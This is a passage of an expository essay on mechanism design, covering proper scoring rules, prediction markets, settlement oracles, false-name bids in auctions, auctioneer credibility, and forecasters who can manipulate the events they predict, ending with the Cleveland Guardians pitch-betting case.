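# When agents can influence the outcome, the evidence or the scoring of an incentive mechanism

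## What incentive-compatible mechanisms promise and what they assume

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or actions into decisions and payments. In an auction for a painting, for example, bidders submit bids, and the rules determine who gets the painting and at what price. Elections, insurance contracts, examinations and betting markets are also mechanisms. The designer usually lacks information that the participants have, such as how much the painting is worth to each bidder, and the participants may gain by hiding or misstating it. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to create rules under which participants do best by being honest.

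Economists have found many rules that they can prove make honesty a participant's best choice. Each proof assumes that the participant can only send a report, place a bid, or pick from a list of actions that the designer wrote down. If a forecaster can also cause the event she was asked about, or bribe the official who records it, the proof does not cover those choices, and honesty may no longer be best for her.

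### Reports, payoffs and incentive compatibility

The theory began with the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a system of communication in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. A report is a message in which a participant states, truthfully or not, something he knows privately. A participant's payoff is what the outcome is worth to him, including any money he receives or pays. In 1972 Hurwicz added the idea of incentive compatibility. A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice among the actions the designer modeled.

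A village deciding whether to build a bridge can use a mechanism of this kind, which Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves devised in the early 1970s. Each villager reports what the bridge is worth to him. If the reports add up to more than the cost, the village builds the bridge and each villager pays the cost minus the sum of everyone else's reports. Suppose the bridge costs 100 and the others report 70 in total. A villager who values it at 40 and reports honestly pays 30 and is 10 better off. He would still pay 30 if he claimed 35, but the bridge would not be built if he claimed 25. A villager who values the bridge at 20 would lose 10 by claiming 40, because he would also pay 30. A villager's report can affect whether the village builds, but not what he pays if it does, so honesty is his best choice whatever the others report. One drawback is that the payments do not generally add up to the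 cost of the bridge.

Plans that look just as fair can reward lying. In his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) considers a seller who values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer who values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each trader knows only his or her own. A mediator asks both for their values, recommends a trade whenever the buyer's is higher, and sets the price halfway between them. If the seller's value is $0 and he reports it truthfully, he sells at $10 or $50, depending on the buyer's value, for an expected profit of $30. If he claims $80 instead, he sells only half the time, but at $90, for an expected profit of $45.

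Myerson repairs the plan by changing prices and adding chance. If the seller reports $0 and the buyer $20, the price is now $20; if they report $80 and $100, it is $80. In both cases the mediator recommends the trade only five times in six. The seller with a value of $0 now expects $33.33 whether he lies or tells the truth, so he has no reason to lie. However, one time in twelve the traders miss a deal that could have helped them both. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel committee's popular account, explains that no mechanism that people join voluntarily can bring about every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller with private values like these.

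Myerson notes in a footnote that the repaired plan works only if the two traders speak to the mediator separately. If the seller found out that the buyer had already admitted to $100, and the prices and probabilities stayed the same, he would claim $80 and expect about $67, against $50 for telling the truth.

The most general result of the theory is the revelation principle. If people reach an outcome in equilibrium under some mechanism, meaning that each does the best they can given what the others do, then a mechanism that asks for their private information and makes honesty an equilibrium can produce the same outcome. A designer looking for the best mechanism therefore needs to consider only incentive-compatible ones.

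The proof starts with a mechanism under which people lie. A mediator could instead ask them for the truth and then tell, on each person's behalf, the lie that person would have told. Nobody gains by deceiving the mediator, because the mediator already tells the lie they would have chosen. The argument requires this mediator to be what Myerson calls "trustworthy". It also assumes that anyone can send any message, so it can fail when only some people can produce a given piece of evidence.

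### Paying for an honest forecast

Much of what follows concerns forecasts, where the private information is a probability. Neyman, in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), imagines paying a meteorologist for the chance of rain. A natural scheme pays her p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry, where p is the probability she reported, but this rewards misreporting. If she believes the chance is 0.3, an honest report earns her 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 on average, while a report of 0 earns 0.70. She does best by reporting 0 if she thinks rain is less likely than not, and 1 if she thinks it is more likely.

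A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. It is a payment for a probability forecast whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports what he believes; Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The standard example, and the one used from here on, is the quadratic rule:

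pay = 1 − (x − p)²

Here p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The two schemes compare as follows for a forecaster who believes the chance is 0.3.

| Report p | Quadratic pay if the event happens | Quadratic pay if it does not | Expected quadratic pay | Expected pay under the bad scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
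| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The honest report earns 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 for certain, which is less. To see that 0.3 beats every other report as well, write b for the forecaster's belief and multiply out the expected pay, as Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, do in a closely related calculation:

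b[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − b)[1 − p²] = 1 − b(1 − b) − (p − b)²

The forecaster's report appears only in the last term, which is zero when p equals b and counts against him otherwise. Moving the report 0.2 away from his belief worsens his expected score by 0.04, while moving it 0.1 away worsens it by only 0.01. He therefore always has an incentive to report his true belief, but the incentive against small misreports is weak.

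Forecasting sites use rules from this family. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgement Open scores its users with the Brier score, another name for the quadratic rule, and Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome.

The guarantee covers a forecaster who wants the highest expected score. A contest that awards one prize to the top scorer gives forecasters a different aim, even if it scores them with a proper rule. Frongillo and colleagues describe three people forecasting an event whose true chance is 0.5. Alice says 0.5, Bob 0.9 and Charlie 0.1. Alice is the best forecaster but cannot win, because Bob beats her if the event happens and Charlie beats her if it does not. She would do better to report 0 or 1. The winner of a 2017 basketball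 forecasting contest on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, admitted to skewing his predictions.

### Prediction markets

A prediction market collects forecasts from many people by letting them trade contracts, which usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract trades at $0.30, observers read the price as a 30% chance of the event. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) considers this reading safe enough for typical uses, despite some known caveats. In most public markets, traders deal with one another, so one person's gain is another's loss.

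A sponsor who wants information can also pay for it. The economist Robin Hanson showed how to do this with a market based on a scoring rule. The market always displays a current forecast, which anyone may replace. Once the result is known, each trader who replaced a forecast receives the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Traders therefore earn money for improving the forecast and lose money for making it worse.

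Under the same quadratic rule, a trader who believes the event has a probability of 0.3 moves a market that stands at 0.5 to 0.3. If the event happens, she loses 0.24 (0.51 − 0.75), and if it does not, she gains 0.16 (0.91 − 0.75). Her expected gain is 0.04, the same margin as in the table. If she had moved the market to 0.1, her expected gain would have been zero. Each trader is paid her forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score, so the payments to all traders add up to the last forecast's score minus the opening one. This keeps the sponsor's bill small, and in a market that opens at 0.5 the sponsor never owes more than 0.25, however many people trade.

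### Settlement and oracles

Somebody must establish what happened before the market can make any of these payments. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process, called settlement, into weighing the evidence under the rules the market published beforehand, declaring the winning outcome, and paying the holders of winning contracts. Losing contracts become worthless. A mistake in settlement therefore gives one group of traders money that belongs to another.

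Some markets run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A program stored there can hold traders' money and pay it out automatically, but it can read only what is on the ledger, so it needs an oracle, a service that supplies facts about the outside world, such as a price or who won an election.

Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways of obtaining a result. The first is an automatic data feed, such as the oracle network Chainlink supplies. This suits questions about the price of a cryptocurrency, but it is little use for a question such as whether two governments have reached an agreement, because someone must read the evidence and interpret the rules. The second is for a company to do that work itself, as the prediction market Kalshi does, which takes staff time on every market. The third is for the platform to pay outsiders to do it.

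Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a blockchain, settles its contracts through a service called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody objects, in which case the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote, and their vote decides who receives the money. According to a Polymarket spokeswoman in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, only 0.2% of contracts go to a vote.

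### What the guarantee takes for granted

Theorists have relaxed several of the conditions behind these results. The calculations above assume that people care only about their average winnings, not about risk. Many proofs about markets assume that traders consider only their current trade. Paying several experts separately by a proper rule also gives them an opportunity to collude, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* offers a fix for this. In all of this work, participants still only report or trade.

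Four further assumptions concern what participants can do or want outside the mechanism. Each underlies part of the sum, 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91, that made honesty worth 0.79.

The probabilities 0.3 and 0.7 stay the same whatever the forecaster does, because she cannot affect the event. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) presents scoring as a game against Nature, in which the forecaster states her probabilities and Nature alone then reveals the result. If the forecaster can prevent the event, she reports 0, prevents it and collects the full payment of 1.

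This calculation counts only the payment because it assumes the forecaster has no interest in what anyone does with her forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, observes that scoring rules usually rest on this assumption and calls it "patently false" in many real uses, since people tend to ask for forecasts when they have a decision to make. When the assumption fails, a forecaster who would gain more than 0.04 from a particular decision reports 0.5 instead of 0.3 if that is needed to bring the decision about.

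The formula refers to what happened, but the sponsor pays according to what somebody recorded. The two agree only if the participant cannot affect the record. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (2016), state that prediction markets need a trusted entity to verify the true outcome at the end. When this assumption fails, a participant can have the opposite result recorded without changing the event itself.

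Finally, the mechanism assumes that the participant cannot alter the scoring, so the announced formula determines the payments of 0.51 and 0.91. Hurwicz's definition of a mechanism includes this assumption, because it fixes the rule before anyone sends a message. If the assumption fails, the participant can change the program that computes the payment so that it returns 1 for any report and any event.

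## Actions the proof leaves out

A proof that honesty is the best action on average applies to a particular set of actions, called the modeled action space, M. For the quadratic scoring rule, M contains every probability from 0 to 1 that a forecaster could report. Let A be the set of actions she can actually take. If A contains nothing outside M, no available action beats honesty on average. If A is larger, honesty still beats everything else in M, but the proof does not cover the rest of A. For example, preventing the event to collect the full payment is in A but not in M.

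The theorem is still true in that case. The mistake is applying it to people who have options it does not describe. Rechecking the mathematics will not reveal this, so somebody has to find out what the participants can do.

This limit already appears in Hurwicz's 1972 definition of cheating, which Akbarpour and Li (2020) quote in *Credible Auctions*. He defined cheating as behavior that a participant can make look "legal" by misstating his preferences or what he owns. Incentive compatibility guarantees against this kind of cheating but not against bribery or sabotage, because no false statement about one's preferences would make them look legal.

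### The true game

Hurwicz took up these other actions in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He calls a strategy "legal" if the mechanism permits it and "illegal" if it is feasible but breaks the mechanism's rules. Players can choose either kind, and they face the real consequences of their choice. Hurwicz calls this larger game the "true game".

Hurwicz argues that an equilibrium can need enforcement because a player may gain by switching to an illegal strategy. Some economists had claimed that it needs none, since by definition nobody gains by departing from it alone, but that definition covers only departures to other legal strategies. These economists also assumed that somebody would carry out the result. A law creating a pension does not by itself collect the money, check who qualifies or send the payments.

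In his terms, enforcement succeeds when illegal strategies are less attractive than legal ones in the true game. He considers requiring this no matter what the other players do, but finds that too strict, because a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying rules that everyone else is breaking.

The enforcers are also players in the true game. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards, which seems to require an endless chain of them. Hurwicz offers several ways to end the chain. Some rules need no guard. For example, a parking lot can enforce a ban on leaving by the wrong exit with a device that slashes the tires of drivers who try. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, want the rules kept and have the power to make others keep them. Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corruption. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle.

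Hurwicz acknowledges that the circle works only if watching a guard makes him honest. It did not work in one agency he describes, where officials took bribes and gave a share to their supervisors, who passed a share further up. Ambitious judicial officials eventually ended the scheme with a sting operation that also helped their careers. He concludes that enforcement is often possible but depends on the society and the rule, and he gives Prohibition as an example of a rule that nobody enforced effectively.

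### One bidder, two names

An agent can sometimes defeat a strong guarantee with just one extra email address. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG, applies the principle of the village bridge to the sale of several items. Bidders report what each item and each combination is worth to them, and the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner pays the loss his presence causes the other bidders, which is the most value they could have had without him minus the value they get with him. With only one item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

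Ausubel and Milgrom prove in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* that telling the truth is each bidder's best choice whatever the others report. A bidder's payoff is his own value plus the value the others report for what they receive, minus the value the others could have had without him. His report does not affect the amount subtracted, and the auctioneer maximizes the sum of the first two terms if the bidder tells the truth.

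Suppose the auctioneer sells two neighboring plots of land, each too small to build on. Bidder 1 values the pair at 6, bidder 2 values it at 5, and neither has any use for a single plot. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 wins and pays 5. Bidder 2 could win by claiming more than 6, but he would then pay 6 for land worth 5 to him.

Now bidder 2 registers twice, as Ann and as Bob. Ann bids 5 for the east plot and Bob bids 5 for the west plot. Their bids add up to 10, which beats bidder 1's 6, so both win. Without Ann, the best allocation would give both plots to bidder 1, for a value of 6. With Ann, the others' reported value is 5, all from Bob. Ann therefore pays 6 − 5 = 1, and by the same calculation Bob pays 1. Bidder 2 gets both plots for 2 and gains 3. The seller receives 2 instead of 5, and the land goes to the bidder who values it less.

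Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) give this example with values of 100 and 80 in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*. If Ann and Bob had each bid 6, they would have paid nothing.

Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara were the first to analyze such false-name bids. In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (2002), they show that even a bidder who would win by bidding honestly can gain from them. In their example, such a bidder pays 10 under two names instead of 12 under one. They also prove that no auction can both resist false names and always give the items to the people who value them most.

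The two plots are enough to show why. Suppose bidder 1 faces two other people who each value one plot at 5. An efficient auction must give them the plots. It can charge each of them only about 1, because either could claim a value just above 1, still win, and pay no more than he claimed. If bidder 1 instead faces one woman who values each plot at 5, the auction can charge her only about 2 for both, because at a higher price she would bid as two people. But this limit, which removes the gain from false names, makes an ordinary lie profitable. A man who values each plot at 2.50 can claim to value each at 5, win, and pay about 2, although bidder 1 values the pair more.

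An auctioneer can resist false names by giving up some efficiency. She could sell both plots as a single lot to the highest bidder at the second-highest bid, and an extra name would then only risk raising the price. But if two people valued one plot each at 5, the lot would still go to bidder 1, for a total value of 6 instead of 10. VCG also resists false names when every bidder treats the items as substitutes. If bidder 1 valued each plot separately at 3, Ann and Bob would pay 3 each, for a total of 6, which is more than the pair is worth to bidder 2.

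A proof that an auction resists false names covers only the actions in its model. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an auction of two items in which one bidder offers $100 for the pair and another offers $40 for the first item. A third bidder values only the second item, at $20, and loses if she bids honestly. But suppose she bids $100 for the first item under one false name and $60 for the second under another. She wins both items, owing $40 under the first name and nothing under the second, so she abandons the first account and keeps the second item for free. The standard definition of resistance to false names did not account for bidders abandoning a winning bid, and Guo and Conitzer proposed a broader definition in 2010.

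### When an outside action pays

A participant who cares about his average winnings gains from an action outside M when

S × Δp > c + q × F

Here S is the stake, meaning how much better off he is winning than losing, and Δp is how much the action raises his probability of winning. On the other side, c is the action's direct cost, q is his chance of getting caught, and F is the penalty, such as a fine. For bidder 2, winning is worth 3 and the second name raises his chance of winning from 0 to 1, so he gains if the name costs him less than 3 and nobody can punish him.

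Suppose a trader holds 1,000 contracts that each pay $1 if an event happens. If he can raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.5, he gains $200 on average. If doing so costs him $50 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine, his expected cost is $150, so he makes an expected profit of $50. In Hurwicz's terms, enforcement succeeds when no illegal action open to the players has an expected gain greater than its expected cost.

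A designer can reverse the inequality by cutting the stake, cutting the influence or raising the cost. A limit of 100 contracts would reduce the trader's gain to $20, but it would also reduce the reward for useful research. Someone who discovers that a contract selling at $0.30 is worth $0.40 could expect to make $10 instead of $100.

Conitzer and Yokoo show how to cut influence in an online vote between two options. Suppose a voter gains 1 if her side wins. Under majority rule, one extra vote in a tied election raises her side's chance from 0.5 to 1, so a second account is worth 0.5 to her. They consider a rule under which each vote of lead adds only 0.01 to the probability of winning, so a second account is worth at most 0.01. Even a small nuisance in registering is then enough to deter her. But an option 25 votes ahead loses a quarter of the time, though such narrow leads should be rare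 in a large election.

Checking identities makes false names harder to use, and the operator does not have to check everyone. If the auctioneer asks both Ann and Bob for identification, bidder 2 can answer for only one of them. The auctioneer strikes out the other, and the remaining bid of 5 loses to bidder 1's 6. Fees and other hurdles are less reliable. *Identity Amortization* (2026) examines systems in which a participant can pay for a required resource once and reuse it for many identities, so each extra name costs less than the designer intended. Heavy fines do not help if nobody can trace the person behind an account, because q is then close to zero.

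### When the operator breaks the rules

The operator of a mechanism may also have actions that the proof leaves out. In a sealed second-price auction, a bidder who wins with $100 expects to pay the next-highest bid. If that bid is $70, the auctioneer can say it was $99 and keep the difference. Akbarpour and Li call a deviation like this safe, because everything each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. They call a mechanism credible if the operator cannot gain from any safe deviation.

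A Connecticut auctioneer admitted charging a trusting elderly customer the full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021), sellers also often overcharged the winner, though usually by less than they could have.

A first-price auction removes this opportunity, because the winner pays her own bid and knows what it was. However, it gives bidders a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. In an ascending auction, honesty is the bidders' best choice, and the auctioneer also has reason to follow the rules, since a fake bid may make a bidder quit and leave the item unsold. But the sale is slower and takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that no auction that maximizes revenue and charges only winners can combine a single sealed round, credibility, and honesty as each bidder's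 best choice whatever others do.

This theorem also models only some of the possible actions. It assumes that each bidder knows whether he received the object and what he paid. According to a footnote, this rules out an auctioneer who hires pickpockets or sells counterfeit copies. The theorem also assumes that bidders know the seller's best minimum price. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) drops this last assumption by making the seller's cost private, and the first-price auction is then no longer credible.

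In their example, two bidders each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. A seller with no costs should set a minimum of 1 for both. But after the first bidder offers 1.67, she can pretend to have high costs and tell the second bidder that her minimum is 2. He accepts half the time, which raises her expected revenue from 1.67 to about 1.83. Neither bidder can detect the lie. The ascending auction remains credible here. Announcing the minimum publicly also prevents this deviation, unless the seller colludes with a bidder before the announcement.

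### Lies, events, records and judges

People often use the word "manipulation" for several actions that need different remedies. Suppose a company uses the quadratic rule to pay a factory manager for forecasting whether her factory will ship 1,000 machines this month. She can interfere at four points.

| What she changes | Example | What is false afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Her report | She believes the chance is 0.3 and reports 0.5 | The forecast |
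| The event | She holds machines back so that the total stays below 1,000 | Nothing |
| The record | The factory ships 900 machines and she enters 1,000 in the log | The log |
| The judge or scorer | She bribes the auditor, or edits the program that computes her pay | The verdict or the payment |

Outcome manipulation changes the event, while measurement tampering changes only the record of it. The scoring rule discourages only the false report. A more accurate log would not stop the manager from holding machines back, because it would correctly show that they never left. A second, independent count would expose a false log, but it would not help if she had bribed the auditor, just as good evidence does not help a prediction market whose voters have taken bribes.

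Some lies also fall outside the proof. VCG's guarantee covers lies about values, but it assumes that each person bids under one name. If one person bids as both Ann and Bob, the auction accepts both bids, and the lie is about how many people are bidding.

A tennis player who loses on purpose is harder to classify, because the answer depends on which mechanism is in question and what determines its payments or prizes. If he has bet against himself, he has manipulated the outcome in the betting market: he changed the event itself, and the scoreboard correctly records his loss. In the tournament, however, the match is meant to show who plays better, so his play is a kind of report about his ability. Losing on purpose is then a lie within the rules, because he understates his ability through an action open to every player, much as a bidder might understate what a painting is worth to him.

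## Forecasters who can change the event they forecast

A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecaster a higher average score when the event is easier to predict. A forecaster who can influence the event can therefore raise her expected score by making the outcome more certain and then honestly reporting its new probability. The rule doesn't discourage this, because her report is honest.

### Why certainty pays

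Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster who assigns probability q to an event expects to earn 1 − q(1 − q). This amount is lowest, at 0.75, when q = 0.5, and it rises to 1 as q approaches 0 or 1. Its graph is convex, meaning that it curves upward.

At q = 0.3 she expects 0.79, so she gains 0.21 by either preventing the event and reporting 0 or making sure it happens and reporting 1. She will choose the easier option if the gain outweighs the effort, even if that option is the harmful one. The factory manager, for instance, can usually hold back a few machines more easily than she can build extra ones.

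A forecaster with little influence does best by pushing the event's probability further from 0.5. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 raises her expected pay from 0.79 to 0.84, while raising it to 0.4 cuts her expected pay to 0.76. Raising the probability would increase her expected pay only if she could push it above 0.7.

She also has a reason to interfere if she thinks of it only after reporting. If she has honestly reported 0.3, preventing the event raises her pay from an expected 0.79 to a certain 0.91.

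Switching to another strictly proper rule does not remove the problem. Boutilier restates a general theorem that, under any such rule, the expected pay from honest reporting is a strictly convex function of the forecaster's belief. A straight line joining the two ends of a strictly convex curve lies above the curve between them. At a belief of 0.3, expected pay is therefore less than 0.7 times the pay at 0 plus 0.3 times the pay at 1. Because it is below this weighted average, it must be below at least one of the two amounts. Forcing the event in at least one direction therefore always raises the forecaster's expected pay, though the designer can choose the direction.

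### Paying only for the good outcome

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives participants no incentive to act against the interests of the principal, the person who pays for the forecast. They worry, for example, that a prediction market on whether terrorists will attack could encourage an attack, and that a company's market on a product release could encourage sabotage.

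The proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned have been fully characterized. For a yes-or-no event with one good outcome, the expected pay for an honest forecast must be convex in the probability of the good outcome, which keeps the forecaster honest, and must never fall as that probability rises, which keeps sabotage from paying. The quadratic rule fails the second condition because expected pay falls as the probability rises from 0 to 0.5.

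The curve q² passes both tests. Cai, Mahdian and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Markets for Daily Deals*, give the standard recipe for turning a convex curve g into a proper rule. If the forecaster reports p, she receives g(p) + (1 − p)g′(p) if the event happens and g(p) − p·g′(p) if it does not, where g′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. With g(p) = p² and slope 2p, these payments are 2p − p² and −p². A single formula covers both:

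pay = 2px − p²

Here x is 1 if the good event happens and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes q and reports p has expected pay of 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². An honest report earns q² on average, and misreporting lowers her expected pay by (p − q)², as it did under the quadratic rule. Anything that lowers the chance of the good event now lowers her expected pay.

| What a forecaster does if the chance starts at 0.3 | Her honest report | Expected pay, quadratic rule | Expected pay, 2px − p² |
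|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the event alone | 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Prevents it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Makes it certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The new rule is the quadratic rule with a charge of 1 if the good event does not happen. The charge does not depend on the forecaster's report, so she still has no reason to lie. She may end up owing money, though. If she reports 1 and the event does not happen, she loses 1. The principal can prevent this by paying her a fixed fee of 1, which leaves her incentives unchanged but raises the principal's maximum payment from 1 to 2.

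We can also read the formula as a sale of shares in the good outcome. The forecaster buys 2p shares, each worth 1 if the event happens, for a total price of p². The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily as she buys, so she stops when it reaches her probability for the event. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, interpret a related family of rules this way, for experts who both recommend an action and forecast its result. They conclude that, in general, a mechanism for several such experts must not let any of them profit from the project's failure.

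A prediction market lets traders profit from failure, and removing that opportunity is expensive. Shi and colleagues show that with n experts, a principal-aligned mechanism, which removes it, can multiply the principal's cost by a factor proportional to n, compared with a mechanism without this protection. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, summarize the result as a payment up to n times as large.

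Hanson's market pays each trader the difference between two scores. If both scores include a charge of 1 for failure, the charges cancel, and a trader who has lowered the forecast still has a reason to prevent the event. The principal can avoid this by scoring every expert separately with 2px − p², but the extra cost comes from paying each of them. One expert who believes the chance is 0.8 earns 0.64 on average, and ten such experts earn 6.40 in total, whereas adding traders to Hanson's market does not increase the most that the sponsor can owe.

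The principal must also know in advance which outcome is good. If a company pays 2px − p² for forecasts of a release by March, its employees gain by making that release more likely, and the easiest way may be to skip a safety test. If the release turns out to be a mistake, the company has paid them to bring it about. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the principal's interests are uncertain and find a similar overpayment.

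When there are more than two outcomes, the principal also learns less. Suppose a project can earn $0, $1 million or $2 million. One expert gives these outcomes chances of 20%, 60% and 20%, and another gives them 30%, 40% and 30%. Both forecasts give an average of $1 million. If the rule paid more for one forecast, an expert who could shift the odds freely would gain by moving them toward that forecast, even if this slightly lowered the average. A principal-aligned rule must therefore pay the same for both. Because it can't penalize an expert who believes one and reports the other, the principal learns the average profit but not the risk.

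### Traders who also vote

In some markets, the traders decide the result themselves, as when members of a committee bet on its decision. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models this with two people, Alice and Bob. Each privately receives a signal, 0 or 1, about the matter they will vote on.

In the first stage, Alice and Bob can trade in a Hanson-style market that opens at 0.5. Alice trades first, and Bob may or may not trade after her. In the second stage, both vote 0 or 1 at the same time, and the contract pays the average of the two votes. Under the model's assumptions, Bob votes according to his signal if he has not traded. A player who has traded chooses the vote that makes the trade most profitable.

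If Alice has raised the price above 0.5, she votes 1 whatever her signal was. Bob's best reply depends on how far she raised it. Under the quadratic rule, if the price is below 0.75, he does best to raise it to 1 and vote 1 as well. If the price is above 0.75, he does best to return it to 0.5 and vote 0, which makes the average vote 0.5.

If Alice expects Bob to trade, she therefore raises the price only to 0.75. Bob then raises it to 1, both vote 1, and she earns 0.1875 while he earns 0.0625. Together they collect 0.25, the most the sponsor can owe. If Alice had raised the price to 1 herself, Bob would have had nothing to gain by agreeing with her. He would have returned the price to 0.5 and voted 0, earning 0.25 at her expense.

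Chakraborty and Das call this equilibrium collusive, although Alice and Bob never need to speak to each other. Alice's price reveals only which signal she thinks Bob is more likely to have, and if Bob trades, his vote does not depend on his signal.

Alice behaves differently if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that his signal is 1. If she is sure he will stay out of the market, she sets the price at 0.875, halfway between her own vote of 1 and the 0.75 she expects from him. This is an accurate forecast of the result, even if her vote contradicts her signal. But uncertainty about whether Bob will trade prevents collusive pricing only when he is almost sure to stay out. In this example, Alice switches to the collusive price once the chance that he will trade exceeds about 4.6%.

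Whenever Bob trades, the final price matches the result exactly. Checking the market's accuracy would therefore reveal no problem, even if both traders had voted against their signals.

The model is deliberately close to a worst case. Each trader controls half the result, and Chakraborty and Das exclude large elections, where one vote hardly matters. A false vote also carries no penalty in the model, whereas a real committee member might lose her position. Limiting stakes can help. Wüthrich and colleagues describe a later model in which no trader can spend more than a set budget in the market, and a suitably designed second stage produces a truthful result.

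### Rival traders inside a company

Alice and Bob profit by pushing the result the same way, but traders who disagree push it in opposite directions. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) studies a market on whether a company will finish a project by its deadline. The traders are employees who can help or hinder the project, at a cost that rises ever faster with the size of the push.

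Optimistic employees buy contracts that pay if the project succeeds and then help it along, while pessimistic ones bet against it and hold it back. Their efforts partly cancel out, so some of their work is wasted.

The net effect of these opposing efforts tends to move the project's chances toward 0.5. Suppose an optimist thinks the chance of success is 0.4 and a pessimist, equally averse to risk, thinks it is 0.1. An effort that doubles the odds raises the optimist's estimate to 0.57. An equal effort by the pessimist halves the odds but lowers his estimate only to 0.05. Because the optimist's effort changes his estimate more, he tries harder, and an unlikely project becomes somewhat more likely to succeed. When success is likely, the pessimist tries harder for the same reason. A lone forecaster under the quadratic rule has the opposite incentive, because she gains by making an unlikely event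 even less likely.

Ottaviani and Sørensen prove this pattern for two traders, assuming that traders ignore how their own purchases affect the price. They leave it to others to measure how much manipulation happens in real companies. In their model, the price still reflects the project's chances after traders have interfered with it, but opening the market changes those chances even if the executive only wanted to learn them.

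### Spoken words and single pitches

Some contracts are easier to influence than those on a whole project because they depend on something one person can do in a second. Prediction markets offer contracts on whether a speaker will say a particular word, for example in a speech or on a company's earnings call. A regulator has issued an advisory about these contracts. If the speaker secretly buys 1,000 of them at $0.10 each, he pays $100 and collects $1,000 after saying the word. He could just as easily bet against the word and avoid saying it.

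Gamblers can also bet on a single baseball pitch, such as whether it will be a strike or a ball (a pitch outside the strike zone that the batter does not swing at). In November 2025, American prosecutors accused two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, of throwing prearranged pitches for bettors. According to the allegations in Complex's *Judge Keeps Wire Fraud Charge Alive Against Guardians Pitchers*, Ortiz was to receive about $5,000 for throwing a ball in June 2025, and Clase another $5,000 for arranging it. The bettors allegedly staked about $13,000 on that pitch and collected about $26,000.

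On these figures, the bettors spent $10,000 of their $13,000 profit on bribes. If they had been limited to staking $5,000 in total, they would have won about $5,000, too little to bribe both players. Such a limit works only if the bookmaker can stop them from spreading the money over many accounts.

A pitcher does not fully control whether a pitch is a ball or a strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Two Cleveland Guardians pitchers charged with betting on pitches* (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, Clase intended one pitch as a ball, but the batter swung and missed, which made it a strike. Cleveland won that game 7–4. A pitcher can waste one pitch with little risk of losing the game, so a bet on a pitch is easier to fix than a bet on the final result.

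Both men have pleaded not guilty. At their trial in Brooklyn, prosecutors focused on 18 pitches by Clase and two by Ortiz, and said gamblers had made at least $460,000. They argued that "chickens" and "roosters" in text messages were code words for the bets. The defense replied that the messages were about real birds, since Clase was interested in cockfighting, which is legal in his native Dominican Republic. When KSL published *Fate of Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz*, closing arguments had ended and the jury was about to begin deliberating.

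### Causing an event and knowing about it

The prosecutor told the jury in his closing argument that the gamblers either had inside information or were the luckiest in the world, according to KSL's *Prosecutor says Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz*. The gamblers allegedly had inside information, but a pitcher who throws a ball to win a bet also causes the event being bet on.

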